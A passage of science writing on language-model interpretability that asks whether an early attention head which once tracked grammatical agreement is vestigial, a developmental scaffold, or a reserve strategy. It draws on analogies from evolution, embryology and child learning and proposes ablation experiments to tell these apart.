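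Calling the early head that lost its role vestigial, in the evolutionary sense, means that it once handled agreement, still exists, and has lost that function. Measurements at early and late checkpoints can show this, and those by Yao and colleagues largely do. They do not show that the head is useless. It may have taken on another job, just as a penguin's wings no longer work for flight but are excellent flippers. To find out whether it is useless, a researcher would have to remove it and test the model on many kinds of text. Even then, Saphra warns, removing a component can harm performance on a task merely because the component interacts strongly with the rest of the network.

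The comparison with an embryo suggests the early head may have been a scaffold. The notochord, a rod along an embryo's back, sends signals that help organise the spinal cord, and then mostly disappears. Yao and colleagues propose that the early circuit similarly helped the later one form, but they did not test this. A researcher could return to step 2,000, silence the early head and continue training. If the layer-13 head then took over later than it originally did, or never, that would support the scaffold hypothesis. If it took over sooner, the two heads had probably been competing. Silencing a different head that matters equally to the overall loss would show whether any comparable damage has the same effect.

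*Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes simulated networks in which units modelled on a rare type of human brain cell acted as a scaffold for learning. The units made successful learning more reliable, but 80 percent of the networks trained with them kept their full performance when the researchers removed the units afterwards. Tests run only at the end of training would therefore have missed the units' role in learning.

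If the network is more like a child, the early head may be an old strategy that remains available. Children who have learned to recall the answers to addition problems still count when their memory fails. To test whether the early head is a reserve rather than a vestige, the researcher would disable the layer-13 head in the finished model and measure whether the early head takes over, especially on difficult sentences.
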